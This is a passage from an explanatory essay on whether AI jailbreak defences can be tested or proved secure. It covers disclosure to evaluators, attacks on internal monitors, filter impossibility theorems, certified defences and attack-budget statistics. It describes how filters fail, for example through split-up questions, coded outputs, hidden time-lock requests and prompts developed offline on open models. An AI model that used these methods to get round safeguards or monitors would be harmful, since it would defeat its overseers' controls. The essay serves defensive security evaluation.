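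1. Each hacker is bad with probability β and otherwise good. Good hackers report flaws so that the owner can fix them, and bad hackers exploit or sell them. Both kinds are equally skilled on average.
2. The two systems are identical except that examining the open one is free and examining the closed one costs k.
3. Each hacker chooses one system to examine, without knowing what the other will do.
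4. A hacker who examines a system alone finds a flaw. If both examine the same system, the more skilled one is more likely to find it first.
5. The first finder earns a reward, which is V_B for a bad hacker and V_G for a good one. V_B is larger, because exploiting or selling a flaw usually pays better than reporting it.

Suppose a hacker has a chance p_O of being first in the open system and p_C in the closed one. If her reward is V, she does better with the closed system when V × p_C − k is greater than V × p_O, or

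p_C − p_O > k / V.

A hacker with a larger reward needs a smaller advantage to choose the closed system. Suppose k is 1, V_B is 4 and V_G is 2. A bad hacker will examine the closed system if doing so improves her chance of being first by more than 25 percentage points, whereas a good hacker needs an improvement of more than 50. If fewer people examine the closed system, and this improves a hacker's chance by 40 points, bad hackers choose the closed system and good ones choose the open system. Park and Park call this a selection effect. The cost of getting past the secrecy deters both kinds of hacker, but it deters good ones more.

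Park and Park prove that, if V_B is at least 2k, someone who finds a flaw in the closed system is more likely to be bad than someone who finds one in the open system. This holds in every equilibrium of the game, meaning every situation in which neither hacker would gain by changing only her own choice. If the cost k is more than half of V_B, both hackers may leave the closed system alone.

That result applies only if someone finds a flaw, so a closed system might still be safer overall if hardly anyone examined it. The main theorem therefore allows for many hackers and many systems. The number of hackers is random, with an average of λ, and rewards vary from person to person. Bad hackers tend to have higher rewards, and very high rewards are especially rare among good hackers. If λ is large enough, a good hacker is more likely to find a flaw first in any open system than in any closed one,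 and the reverse is true for bad hackers.

The theorem requires a large number of hackers because this makes it unlikely that any system will go unexamined. If five hackers examine a system on average, the chance that nobody examines it is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Park and Park estimate how many hackers are required for one open and one closed system of equal value, when 20% of hackers are bad. In a typical case, where the average reward is 2 for bad hackers and 1 for good ones, ten hackers are enough. If the good hackers' average reward is 1.9, almost the same as the bad hackers', the number rises to 54. In the least favourable case they consider, it is 4,303. These are upper bounds, and the true numbers are probably lower.

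The proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine open systems at no cost. If examination costs every hacker even a little, then when there are very many hackers, only those with the highest rewards examine anything, and the mix of good and bad hackers becomes the same for open and closed systems. Park and Park think that open systems would still be safer with realistic numbers of hackers, but the theorem does not cover that case.

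### Does the model fit safeguards?

The model covers events only up to the discovery of a flaw. In it, discovery by a good hacker is a success because the owner can then fix the problem. With open-source software, the person who finds a flaw can often write the repair too. But outsiders who find a jailbreak can usually only report it, because the AI company alone can retrain its AI model or filter. Blocking the reported prompt may also leave many variants working.

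A simple extension shows how much this matters. Let g be the probability that a good hacker finds a flaw first, b the probability that a bad one does, and r the share of reported flaws that the company fixes in time. If bad hackers eventually find every flaw that remains, the probability that someone exploits the flaw is

b + (1 − r) × g.

Suppose good hackers find a flaw first 80% of the time in an open system and 60% of the time in a closed one. If the company fixes every reported flaw in time, attackers exploit 20% of flaws in the open system and 40% in the closed one. If it fixes half of them in time, the figures are 60% and 70%. If it fixes none, attackers exploit every flaw in both systems, and the only difference is that the closed system delays them longer. The case for opening up a safeguard therefore depends on how well its owner can repair it.

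Park and Park discuss a related problem in ordinary software, where AI tools now find flaws faster than developers can fix them. They suggest that good hackers may get less satisfaction from reporting flaws that nobody repairs, which would widen the gap in rewards and strengthen the selection effect. But slow repairs also make each report less useful, which their model does not include.

In another respect, the model probably overstates the case for secrecy. It assumes that examining a closed system is equally hard for good and bad hackers. For a chatbot, an honest tester who follows the terms of service may be unable to test at all, while a dishonest one needs only an account they are willing to lose.

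A company could remove much of the cost to honest testers without publishing its filter. Park and Park's idea of openness includes promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith and paying them for their reports. Their theorem is about the cost of examining a system, so it supports inviting people to attack a safeguard at least as much as it supports publishing the design.

### Telling evaluators what the public is not told

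A company can also show its defences to selected testers who agree to keep the details confidential. The testers can then attack the system with the knowledge Kerckhoffs assumed an enemy would have, and the public doesn't get a guide to breaking it. Nasr and colleagues recommend this for contests with human attackers, who they think should receive details of every defence in the system.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the access that companies give outside evaluators by how far the evaluators can get into the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. Evaluators at the lowest of the three levels can only send queries and know very little about the system, while those at the highest can examine the model's internals and have comprehensive information. A code of practice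 under the European Union's AI rules calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

Details of the safeguards help evaluators look for weaknesses in the right places and check the company's claims. But Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with access to safety filters could learn the filters' weaknesses and how to get round them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. They think companies can manage the risk with methods that other industries already use, such as non-disclosure agreements, temporary accounts, logs of what each evaluator opened, and on-site reading rooms. For some tests of a model's internals, the company can keep the model and give evaluators an interface that runs the test.

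Outside testers in 2025 often had early access to a model, but early access alone does not show them how its defences work. OpenAI told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that it had worked with the American and British government institutes for AI safety and with three private evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and candidates for the final release. Testers could also have little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

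Some of this work did concern security measures. In September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described its continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. In July 2026, it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors that AI companies use to watch their own systems.

An evaluator can use confidential information in a public report, as METR did in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they monitored AI inside their companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which confidential details it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

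METR also reviewed part of an Anthropic report on the risks of AI that automates research. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. Neither project tested jailbreak defences. In a closer parallel, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

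Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) then went further, arguing that evaluators should work inside companies with the same access as employees. It objects to testing only the final version of a model shortly before release, partly because many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use.

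In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, covering its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, within an agreed scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

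NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but also concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

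A handful of approved evaluators can't replace the large crowd in Park and Park's theorem, and the company chooses the evaluators and decides what they see. When an evaluator fails to break a filter, outsiders need to know whether she had studied its design or had only sent it queries for a week. Apollo Research negotiated for permission to answer that kind of question, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

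## Can the security of a jailbreak defence be defined and proved?

An evaluator who knows a filter's whole design and still fails to break it has not proved that nobody can. Cryptographers can sometimes define exactly what counts as a successful attack and then prove that no attacker within certain limits can succeed. To do the same for a jailbreak defence, someone would first have to define a successful jailbreak through a game like the one with the hidden coin.

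### A jailbreak game

Here is an attempt:

1. A referee (cryptographers call him the challenger) receives the defended model, and the attacker receives its full design. If the defence has a key, the referee draws it now and keeps it hidden.
2. The referee picks a harmful task at random from a list and names it.
3. The attacker sends the model up to q messages, choosing each one after seeing the replies to the earlier ones.
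4. She wins if the replies give her harmful help with the task.

A defence would be (t, q, ε, δ)-secure if every attacker who runs for at most time t and sends at most q messages wins with probability at most ε, and the defended model refuses at most a fraction δ of legitimate requests. Proving this would give an upper bound on the attack success rate, which testing can't do.

The referee can easily count messages, measure computing time and give the attacker the design. He can also let her send any text she likes, since the cipher game doesn't restrict her messages much either. It is harder to define "harmful help" and "legitimate requests".

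A program can decide who wins a cipher game. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can break ciphers, includes a game in which the attacker has to recover a secret key and wins only if her key decrypts a set of test messages correctly. There is no such check for harm. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, harmful content has no formal definition, so researchers let another language model decide what is harmful, which makes the definition circular. People without expertise also struggle to judge harm, for instance to tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce one that works.

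A circular definition also creates a loophole. In an earlier version of *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could use the judge as a filter and reject every answer the judge labels unsafe. The defence would then score as perfectly safe, even if it let harmful answers through. Automatic judges can also miss successful jailbreaks, and *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) warns against using its proposed test as the only basis for certifying a model as safe.

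Views of what is harmful also vary with culture and personal values, as Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Some benchmarks count copying protected text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse it. A poor result on such a benchmark may therefore reflect a design choice rather than a weak defence.

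Even people who agree on what counts as harmful may be unable to tell from an answer's text whether it is harmful. An explanation of how a virus enters cells can help a vaccine researcher or someone who wants to make the virus more dangerous. Encryption avoids this problem because only the intended reader has the key. A jailbreaker is one of the chatbot's users and can ask the same question as the vaccine researcher from the same kind of account.

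The referee also has to judge all the replies together. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) observe in *LLM Censorship* that an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless questions and ask them in separate conversations. Malware, for example, may consist of functions that all have ordinary uses. A real filter would therefore have to connect conversations that may come from different accounts.

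He also has to subtract what the attacker already knew. As Glukhov and colleagues note, a model that supplies only the letters of the alphabet gives no help to someone who must already know the text to put them in order. Rando and colleagues likewise see no new weakness in a model that repeats harmful text the user has typed in. A better winning condition would therefore measure a difference:

Help from the model = Pr[she completes the task with the model] − Pr[she completes it without the model]

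This resembles what cryptographers call an attacker's advantage over guessing, but in the cipher game a guesser wins exactly half the time. Nobody knows how often a given person would succeed at a dangerous task without a chatbot, and measuring it would require watching people attempt the task or a harmless substitute.

Usefulness is also hard to define. A cipher that turned every message into a row of zeros would count as secure in the secrecy game. Cryptographers exclude it with an exact rule that decrypting an encrypted message must return the original. No exact rule excludes the equivalent chatbot, which refuses everything. People use chatbots for an open-ended range of tasks, so δ depends on whose requests the tester collects.

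*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) describes jailbreaking as a game in which the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds. But there are too many possible conversations to specify the game completely, so the proposed defence explores only a sample of them.

### Smaller games with exact answers

Rando and colleagues see little hope of principled defences while the goal is vague and the attacker may send anything. They recommend smaller, formal problems for researchers who want to understand the science. In research on image classifiers, for example, the attacker could change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, often 8/255 of its range, and won if the classifier gave a wrong label. Real attackers don't respect that limit, but it allowed researchers to compare results. Even this simple problem remains largely unsolved after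 a decade.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest training a language model to reveal a key only when it receives one particular input. A program can then check whether the attacker has found the key, without having to judge whether a response is harmful. Unlike in ordinary jailbreak tests, the tester also knows that a successful input exists, so if an attack with an unlimited budget fails, the attack is flawed.

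A scoring program that searches the model's replies for the key can miss a disguised leak, as in Swept AI's test. The referee can avoid this by making the attacker submit the key, as in *CryptanalysisBench*.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that results on small problems may not carry over to real ones. Some image defences that resisted small pixel changes failed when someone altered the colours. People working by hand have found simple rewordings, missed by automatic attacks, that jailbreak most leading chatbots. A model might keep a single key secret and still give instructions for making a weapon, because dangerous knowledge can take countless forms. The small game is therefore more useful for exposing bad defences than for approving good ones, since a defence that can't protect one known string is unlikely to protect a whole field of knowledge.

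Prompt injection is already closer to an exact game. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker's goal is often clear, such as making an agent send an email without authorisation, and a program can check whether the agent sent it.

### What an output filter can't guarantee

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain defences can't work. Glukhov and colleagues model a filter as a rule that sorts all possible texts into permitted and forbidden, and replaces the forbidden ones with a refusal. They focus on rules about what a text means or does.

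Glukhov and colleagues' result about computer programs comes from Rice's theorem of 1953. The theorem shows that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. No filter can therefore sort all programs correctly into harmful and harmless. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a cautious filter that blocks every program it can't verify, though such a filter would refuse many harmless programs.

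Their other theorem does apply to texts of limited length. It makes two main assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user describes.
- If a text is forbidden, so is any coded version of it that the user can decode.

The filter's only input is the final answer, so it can't take into account which codes the user knows. Suppose it permits the sentence "The weather is fine" and forbids some other sentence X. The user may have a code in which "The weather is fine" stands for X, so the filter must forbid that sentence too. The same argument applies to every permitted sentence, so the filter must either permit everything or forbid everything.

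The proof depends on a very strict definition of what is forbidden. A user whose codebook already contains X learns nothing new when the model sends her the code for it. General-purpose encryption is a more serious problem, because it lets her decode an answer she didn't know in advance. But she first has to tell the model how to encode it, and a filter that also reads her messages may detect this. Glukhov and colleagues say their output theorem doesn't cover filters that read both sides of the conversation, or methods that examine the model's internal state.

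They also consider an extreme case, in which an output filter permits only two answers and the model otherwise obeys the user completely. Each reply can still carry one bit of forbidden information. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 replies, so a limit on the number of messages could make the leak too slow to matter.

### Filters weaker than the model

Companies often want a filter that uses much less compute than the model it guards. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no such filter works.

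Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The maker picks two large primes p and q, multiplies them to get n, and chooses a number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which means squaring r repeatedly, t times, and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. Someone who knows p and q can first reduce the exponent to its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For a toy puzzle with p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60. The maker needs only 2⁴ = 16. A solver who sees only n = 77 has to square ten times to reach the same 16. With large primes and a large t, the maker's shortcut saves an enormous amount of work, and using many computers at once doesn't help the solver.

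In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that only the solution to such a puzzle unlocks it. She hides the result in the random choices behind the wording of an ordinary-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues construct the model specially to find hidden puzzles, solve them and obey the requests they unlock. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell the prompt from a harmless one.

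This works only if the filter is much faster than the model. The formal theorem requires the filter's running time to be below t^ε for some unspecified ε less than 1, so it may not apply to a filter that runs only twice as fast as the model. The theorem also allows the filter a slightly larger advantage over guessing than the usual definition of secure encryption does.

Ball and colleagues extend the result in several ways, some of which cover slower filters. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, or if the model has a public key, no polynomial-time filter can detect the harmful prompts. (Polynomial time means the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.) Another theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts rather than only blocking them, and assumes that a hidden watermark can survive the rewriting.

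For output filters, they construct a model whose harmful answers a filter can't distinguish from another model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This requires a kind of harm that is hard to recognise. Their example is a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise.

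| Result | Main assumptions | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glukhov and colleagues, programs | Unlimited memory | A filter that sorts every program correctly | Filters that also block some harmless programs |
| Glukhov and colleagues, output | Model uses any code the user describes; coded text counts as forbidden | An output filter that permits some answers and is certain none hides a forbidden one | Filters that also see the prompt or the model's internals |
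| Ball and colleagues, fast prompt filters | Time-lock puzzles; filter much faster than model | A method that gives every model a reliable fast filter | Particular models; filters that see the internals |
| Ball and colleagues, slower prompt filters | One-way functions or public-key encryption; model cooperates with attacker | The same for any polynomial-time filter | Models that don't cooperate |
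| Ball and colleagues, output | Time-lock puzzles; harm that is hard to recognise | A method that recognises harm in every model's output | Harm that is easy to recognise |

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorems support a weaker claim, that some models exist for which such filters fail. They admit that these models may look contrived, but reply that contrived flaws have become real before, as when thieves took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain in 2016. Their result is a good reason not to trust a filter around a model whose maker might have planted a hidden behaviour. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary chatbot, because an attacker would have to teach the chatbot the code in a message that the filter can read.

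### Does the refuted hypothesis matter?

Several of these theorems assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and in October 2026 a well-known assumption of that type turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula made of three-variable clauses. It held that any algorithm for n variables needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c greater than 0. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, is essentially

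2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

None of the impossibility results uses this hypothesis. Glukhov and colleagues don't assume any problem is computationally hard. Ball and colleagues assume that nobody can take a shortcut through repeated squaring without knowing p and q, or that one-way functions or public-key encryption exist. Those last two assumptions require only that no polynomial-time attack exists, and the new algorithm is far from polynomial time. With natural logarithms and ignoring constants, the fraction log log n / √log n falls only from about 0.71 to 0.63 as n grows from a million to a trillion.

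The time-lock puzzle is no harder than factoring n, because anyone who finds p and q can use the maker's shortcut. But factoring was never believed to take exponential time. The exponent in the best known method's running time grows roughly with the cube root of the number's length, so for large numbers that method is much faster than translating factoring into 3-SAT and running the new algorithm.

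The refutation has also affected other areas of cryptography. kjfriedo reports in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item on the Czech site Root.cz, that researchers in Bochum have posted an algorithm that solves the problem behind elliptic-curve encryption in less than exponential time. This weakens one candidate for the public-key encryption that Ball and colleagues need, but any one secure system would be enough.

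Lattice problems matter because Ball and colleagues hope to base their main theorem on lattice puzzles in future. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), which the cryptographer Nigel Smart had ChatGPT write, uses the new method to derive an attack on some structured lattice problems. The paper does not claim a practical attack, and the method would help only at astronomically large sizes.

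Other developments threaten the puzzle more directly. A large quantum computer could factor n and solve the puzzle quickly, which is why Ball and colleagues are interested in lattices. The undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 might also affect factoring, in which case the main theorem may lose its support. That would remove one argument that a working filter can't exist for every model, but it wouldn't produce such a filter.

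### What certified defences guarantee

Some defences come with a proof. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) distinguishes empirical defences, which have resisted known attacks, from certified defences, which provably resist certain types of attack. These proofs cover only attacks of a particular form, so they avoid the problem of defining harm.

SmoothLLM, which alters several copies of each prompt at random and takes a vote, has a certificate for prompts that consist of a harmful request followed by an added string of characters, or suffix. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formal statement. It assumes that the suffix is k-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. With an odd number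 N of copies, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, j) αʲ (1 − α)^(N−j), summed over j from (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N.

If α is 0.8, a vote among eleven copies raises the defence's chance of success from 80% to about 98.8%. If α is 0.3, the same vote lowers it from 30% to about 7.8%. Voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely, so it helps an attacker who has found a prompt that survives most random changes. The certificate assumes that such prompts don't exist. SmoothLLM's proof can therefore be correct even though adaptive attacks break the defence with success rates mostly above 95%.

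*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a jailbreak to survive k or more changes with a small probability ε. It estimates the necessary probabilities by fitting a curve to measured attack success rates. The relaxed assumption is more realistic, but the guarantee depends on how known attacks behaved, and a new attack may not follow the curve.

Erase-and-check offers a different kind of guarantee. Its suffix version deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter flags a harmful request on its own, erase-and-check will still block that request after an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end, because one of the versions it checks is the original request. This holds for every suffix within the limit,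 however the attacker chose it. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it. With d = 20, the filter has to run 21 times, and each run is another chance to block a harmless prompt.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies random samples of a prompt's tokens and certifies that the overall verdict stays the same if an attacker edits no more than R tokens anywhere in the certified text. Small samples are more likely to miss the edits. In a simplified case with a 100-token prompt and five edited tokens, a random sample of 10 tokens misses all the edits 58% of the time, compared with about 3% for a sample of 50. But 10 tokens out of 100 may be too few to classify the request correctly. A paraphrase can also change most of the tokens in a prompt, far more than such a certificate is likely to allow.

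*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines the conditions behind these guarantees. If an attack doesn't fit the assumption about where the harmful text sits, the certificates for SmoothLLM and erase-and-check don't apply, and users have only the model's own protection. Monitors that add up suspicion over a series of messages might work well against attackers who split up their questions, but their guarantees also depend on assumptions. A standard alarm rule detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms only if suspicion tends to fall during normal use and rise once the attack begins. An attacker who keeps each message unremarkable may prevent that rise.

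Security proofs in cryptography also have limits, but the bound for CBC encryption, for example, restricts the attacker's time and queries and holds whatever method she uses. The jailbreak certificates cover only certain methods, so an adaptive attacker can choose a different one.

### Ciphers rest on failed attacks too

A general proof for a jailbreak defence would need a winning condition that a program can check, and a reduction showing that anyone who wins could also solve a problem that experts believe is hard. Nobody has either for harmful content. Testers can therefore use Kerckhoffs's principle to decide what to tell the attacker, but the attacker's failure doesn't prove that the defence is secure.

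Defenders of current practice can reply that cryptographers have no complete proof for AES either, and trust it because skilled people have failed to break it. Even the theorem about weak filters assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut. Ball and colleagues write that decades of experience support this assumption, but that nobody has proved it. The lack of a proof is therefore no reason to dismiss a jailbreak defence.

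The reply works less well for the evidence that takes the place of proof. Failed attacks on a cipher all test the same exact claim, so experts can settle disputes about it. In August 2026, for example, Daniel Simon claimed to have found a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026) reports that three other researchers proved that the algorithm can't solve its intended problem, no matter how the analysis is repaired. Two people who disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful have no such way to settle their disagreement.

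Evidence about a cipher also lasts longer and covers more systems than evidence about a jailbreak defence. Years of failed attacks on AES support the security of every encryption mode proved secure by reduction to AES. A jailbreak defence protects a particular model, and Rando and colleagues complain that companies often change their models without saying so. Testers may then be unable to tell whether an attack that failed last month would still fail.

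Finally, the argument requires a record of failed attacks. AES has resisted every practical attack for 25 years, whereas Nasr and colleagues, in a single research project, broke most of the twelve defences they tested. A defence that many well-informed attackers had failed to break for years would deserve some of the trust that people place in AES, even without a proof, but none of the twelve has come close to such a record.

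## How much knowledge and money should the test attacker have?

A record of failed attacks is good evidence for a defence only if the attackers had a fair chance of breaking it. That depends on what they knew and what they could spend. Kerckhoffs's principle settles what they should know but sets no budget. Cryptographers choose keys so long that breaking them would take far more resources than any realistic attacker has. Jailbreak defences have no such margin, so the tester's choice of budget can determine whether a defence holds.

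### A day on a cluster of GPUs

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a test should reflect the strength of the defence rather than the limits of the attacker. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but only if that computation is beyond current technology. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can beat in 24 hours does not qualify.

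At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, a day on 100 GPUs costs $7,200, and the 30 GPU-years used to factor RSA-896 would cost roughly $790,000. An 896-bit RSA key is already too weak to rely on, so by cryptographic standards a defence that costs $7,200 to break offers almost no security.

Nasr and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs for their assumptions about the attacker's computing power as well as her knowledge. Kerckhoffs's first requirement, however, was only that the system be undecipherable in practice, and judging that requires some idea of the enemy's resources. A company might likewise ask whether anyone who wants to misuse its chatbot has $7,200 to spend on an attack.

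### What attackers do outside the laboratory

Critics of powerful test attackers say that most real attackers are opportunists. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues made an early version of this argument about image classifiers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They wanted researchers to start with an attacker's goals and abilities. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over instead of calculating a subtle change to its surface. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked at phishing pages that had evaded a machine-learning detector and found that the attackers had used simple tricks.

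In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models. They describe the computing that Nasr and colleagues used as unrealistic. The most capable models are mostly closed, so an outsider sees only their answers, and an attacker who sends many queries risks being noticed. Limbach and colleagues therefore want test attacks to be cheap, need only black-box access, and send few queries to the target. They propose an attack along these lines.

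But they also want an attack to keep improving as it gets more computing power, because only such an attack can approach the model's worst case. Their argument for efficiency is therefore a reason to choose the attack that achieves the most at each budget, not to stop testing at a small one.

The threat of a ban limits queries much more than it limits computing. An attacker can develop a prompt on her own copy of an open-weight model, where nobody is watching, and send only the finished version to the company's chatbot. Many attacks fail on a different model, as the replays by Jain and colleagues showed. Still, a tester of a closed chatbot could reasonably allow a lot of computing and few queries. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so there is no account to close and a limit on queries makes little sense.

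Opportunists are also the wrong attackers to imitate when a single success could be a disaster. A company that wants to keep its model from helping someone build a biological weapon needs to know what the rare attacker with skill, money and patience could do, even if 99 out of 100 people who try are careless.

### The same attack at 3%, 27% and 88%

An attack success rate (ASR) has no definite meaning without a budget. Suppose a tester runs an attack 100 times on one harmful request and gets a harmful answer 3 times. For an attacker who has only one attempt, the success rate is 3%. For larger budgets, Limbach and colleagues use this formula:

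Expected success within n attempts = 1 − C(m − k, n) / C(m, n)

Here m is the number of recorded attempts, k is the number that succeeded, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that n attempts picked at random from the record are all failures. With k = 3 and m = 100, the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Expected success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
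| 50 | 88% |
| 98 | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because the record contains only 97 failures, so any 98 attempts must include a success. A researcher could publish any of these figures from the same record.

The larger figures are also much less certain than they look. Because of sampling error, an attack that succeeded 3 times in 100 could have a true success rate of about 0.6% to 8.5% per attempt. The chance of at least one success in fifty new attempts would then be between 27% and 99%. If none of the 100 attempts had succeeded, the formula would give 0% for every budget up to 100 attempts. Yet the true rate could still be nearly 3%, and at that rate fifty attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

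The formula treats all recorded attempts as equally good. If the attacker learned as she went, her later attempts were probably better than her early ones, so a random selection will overstate what she could have done in her first ten.

A tester also has to apply the formula to each request separately and then average the results. Suppose two models each give harmful answers in 3% of all attempts. The first has a 3% chance of giving a harmful answer on each attempt, whatever the request, while the second always gives one to 3 requests out of 100 and never to the other 97. With fifty attempts per request, an attacker can expect harmful answers to 78% of requests from the first model but only 3% from the second.

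Some public rankings score models on a single attempt. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that one jailbreak attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7% and 6.2% on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt on every chemical request had the same independent chance of success, fifty attempts would succeed 51% of the time against Astra and 95% of the time against Neon. The increase would be much smaller if the successes came from a few badly guarded requests, and readers can't tell from the single-attempt rate which is the case.

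Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break models. In one tally of 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% (157,308) succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) succeeded at least once.

### Hours of expert work

Another measure of a defence's strength is how long a skilled person takes to beat it. UK AISI uses this measure for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across most harmful requests in a domain. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that the second took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain types of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, about the same ratio.

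The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. An attacker with a large enough budget would therefore break all of them, and a test that recorded only whether the attacker eventually succeeded would not distinguish a model that takes 10 minutes to break from one that takes 7 hours. This is a strong argument for measuring the resources an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues can answer their question of whether a defence is secure, but a company choosing between two imperfect defences needs to know which is harder to break.

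Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards rather than to the models' greater intelligence. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Across models, scores on capability benchmarks explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

Expert time did not keep rising fortyfold every six months. In 2026, the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. For the next model, GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's safety documentation.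 These times are for cybersecurity, so they aren't directly comparable with those for biology.

Expert hours are an easy measure of attacker effort to understand, but a hard one to reproduce. An attack that takes one expert seven hours might take another two or twenty, and the count leaves out the expert's years of training. Automation may also make the measure obsolete. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

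### A price list for four models

In July 2026, the Californian nonprofit FAR.AI published a comparison in dollars, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Timm and colleagues tested four companies' flagship models through the companies' paid interfaces for software developers, without access to the models' internals. They mostly used high reasoning settings, which give a model more chance to notice an attack.

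They started with 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each combination then went through three stages, separately for each model and domain:

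1. The testers tried it on 8 harmful requests and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried it on 24 other requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
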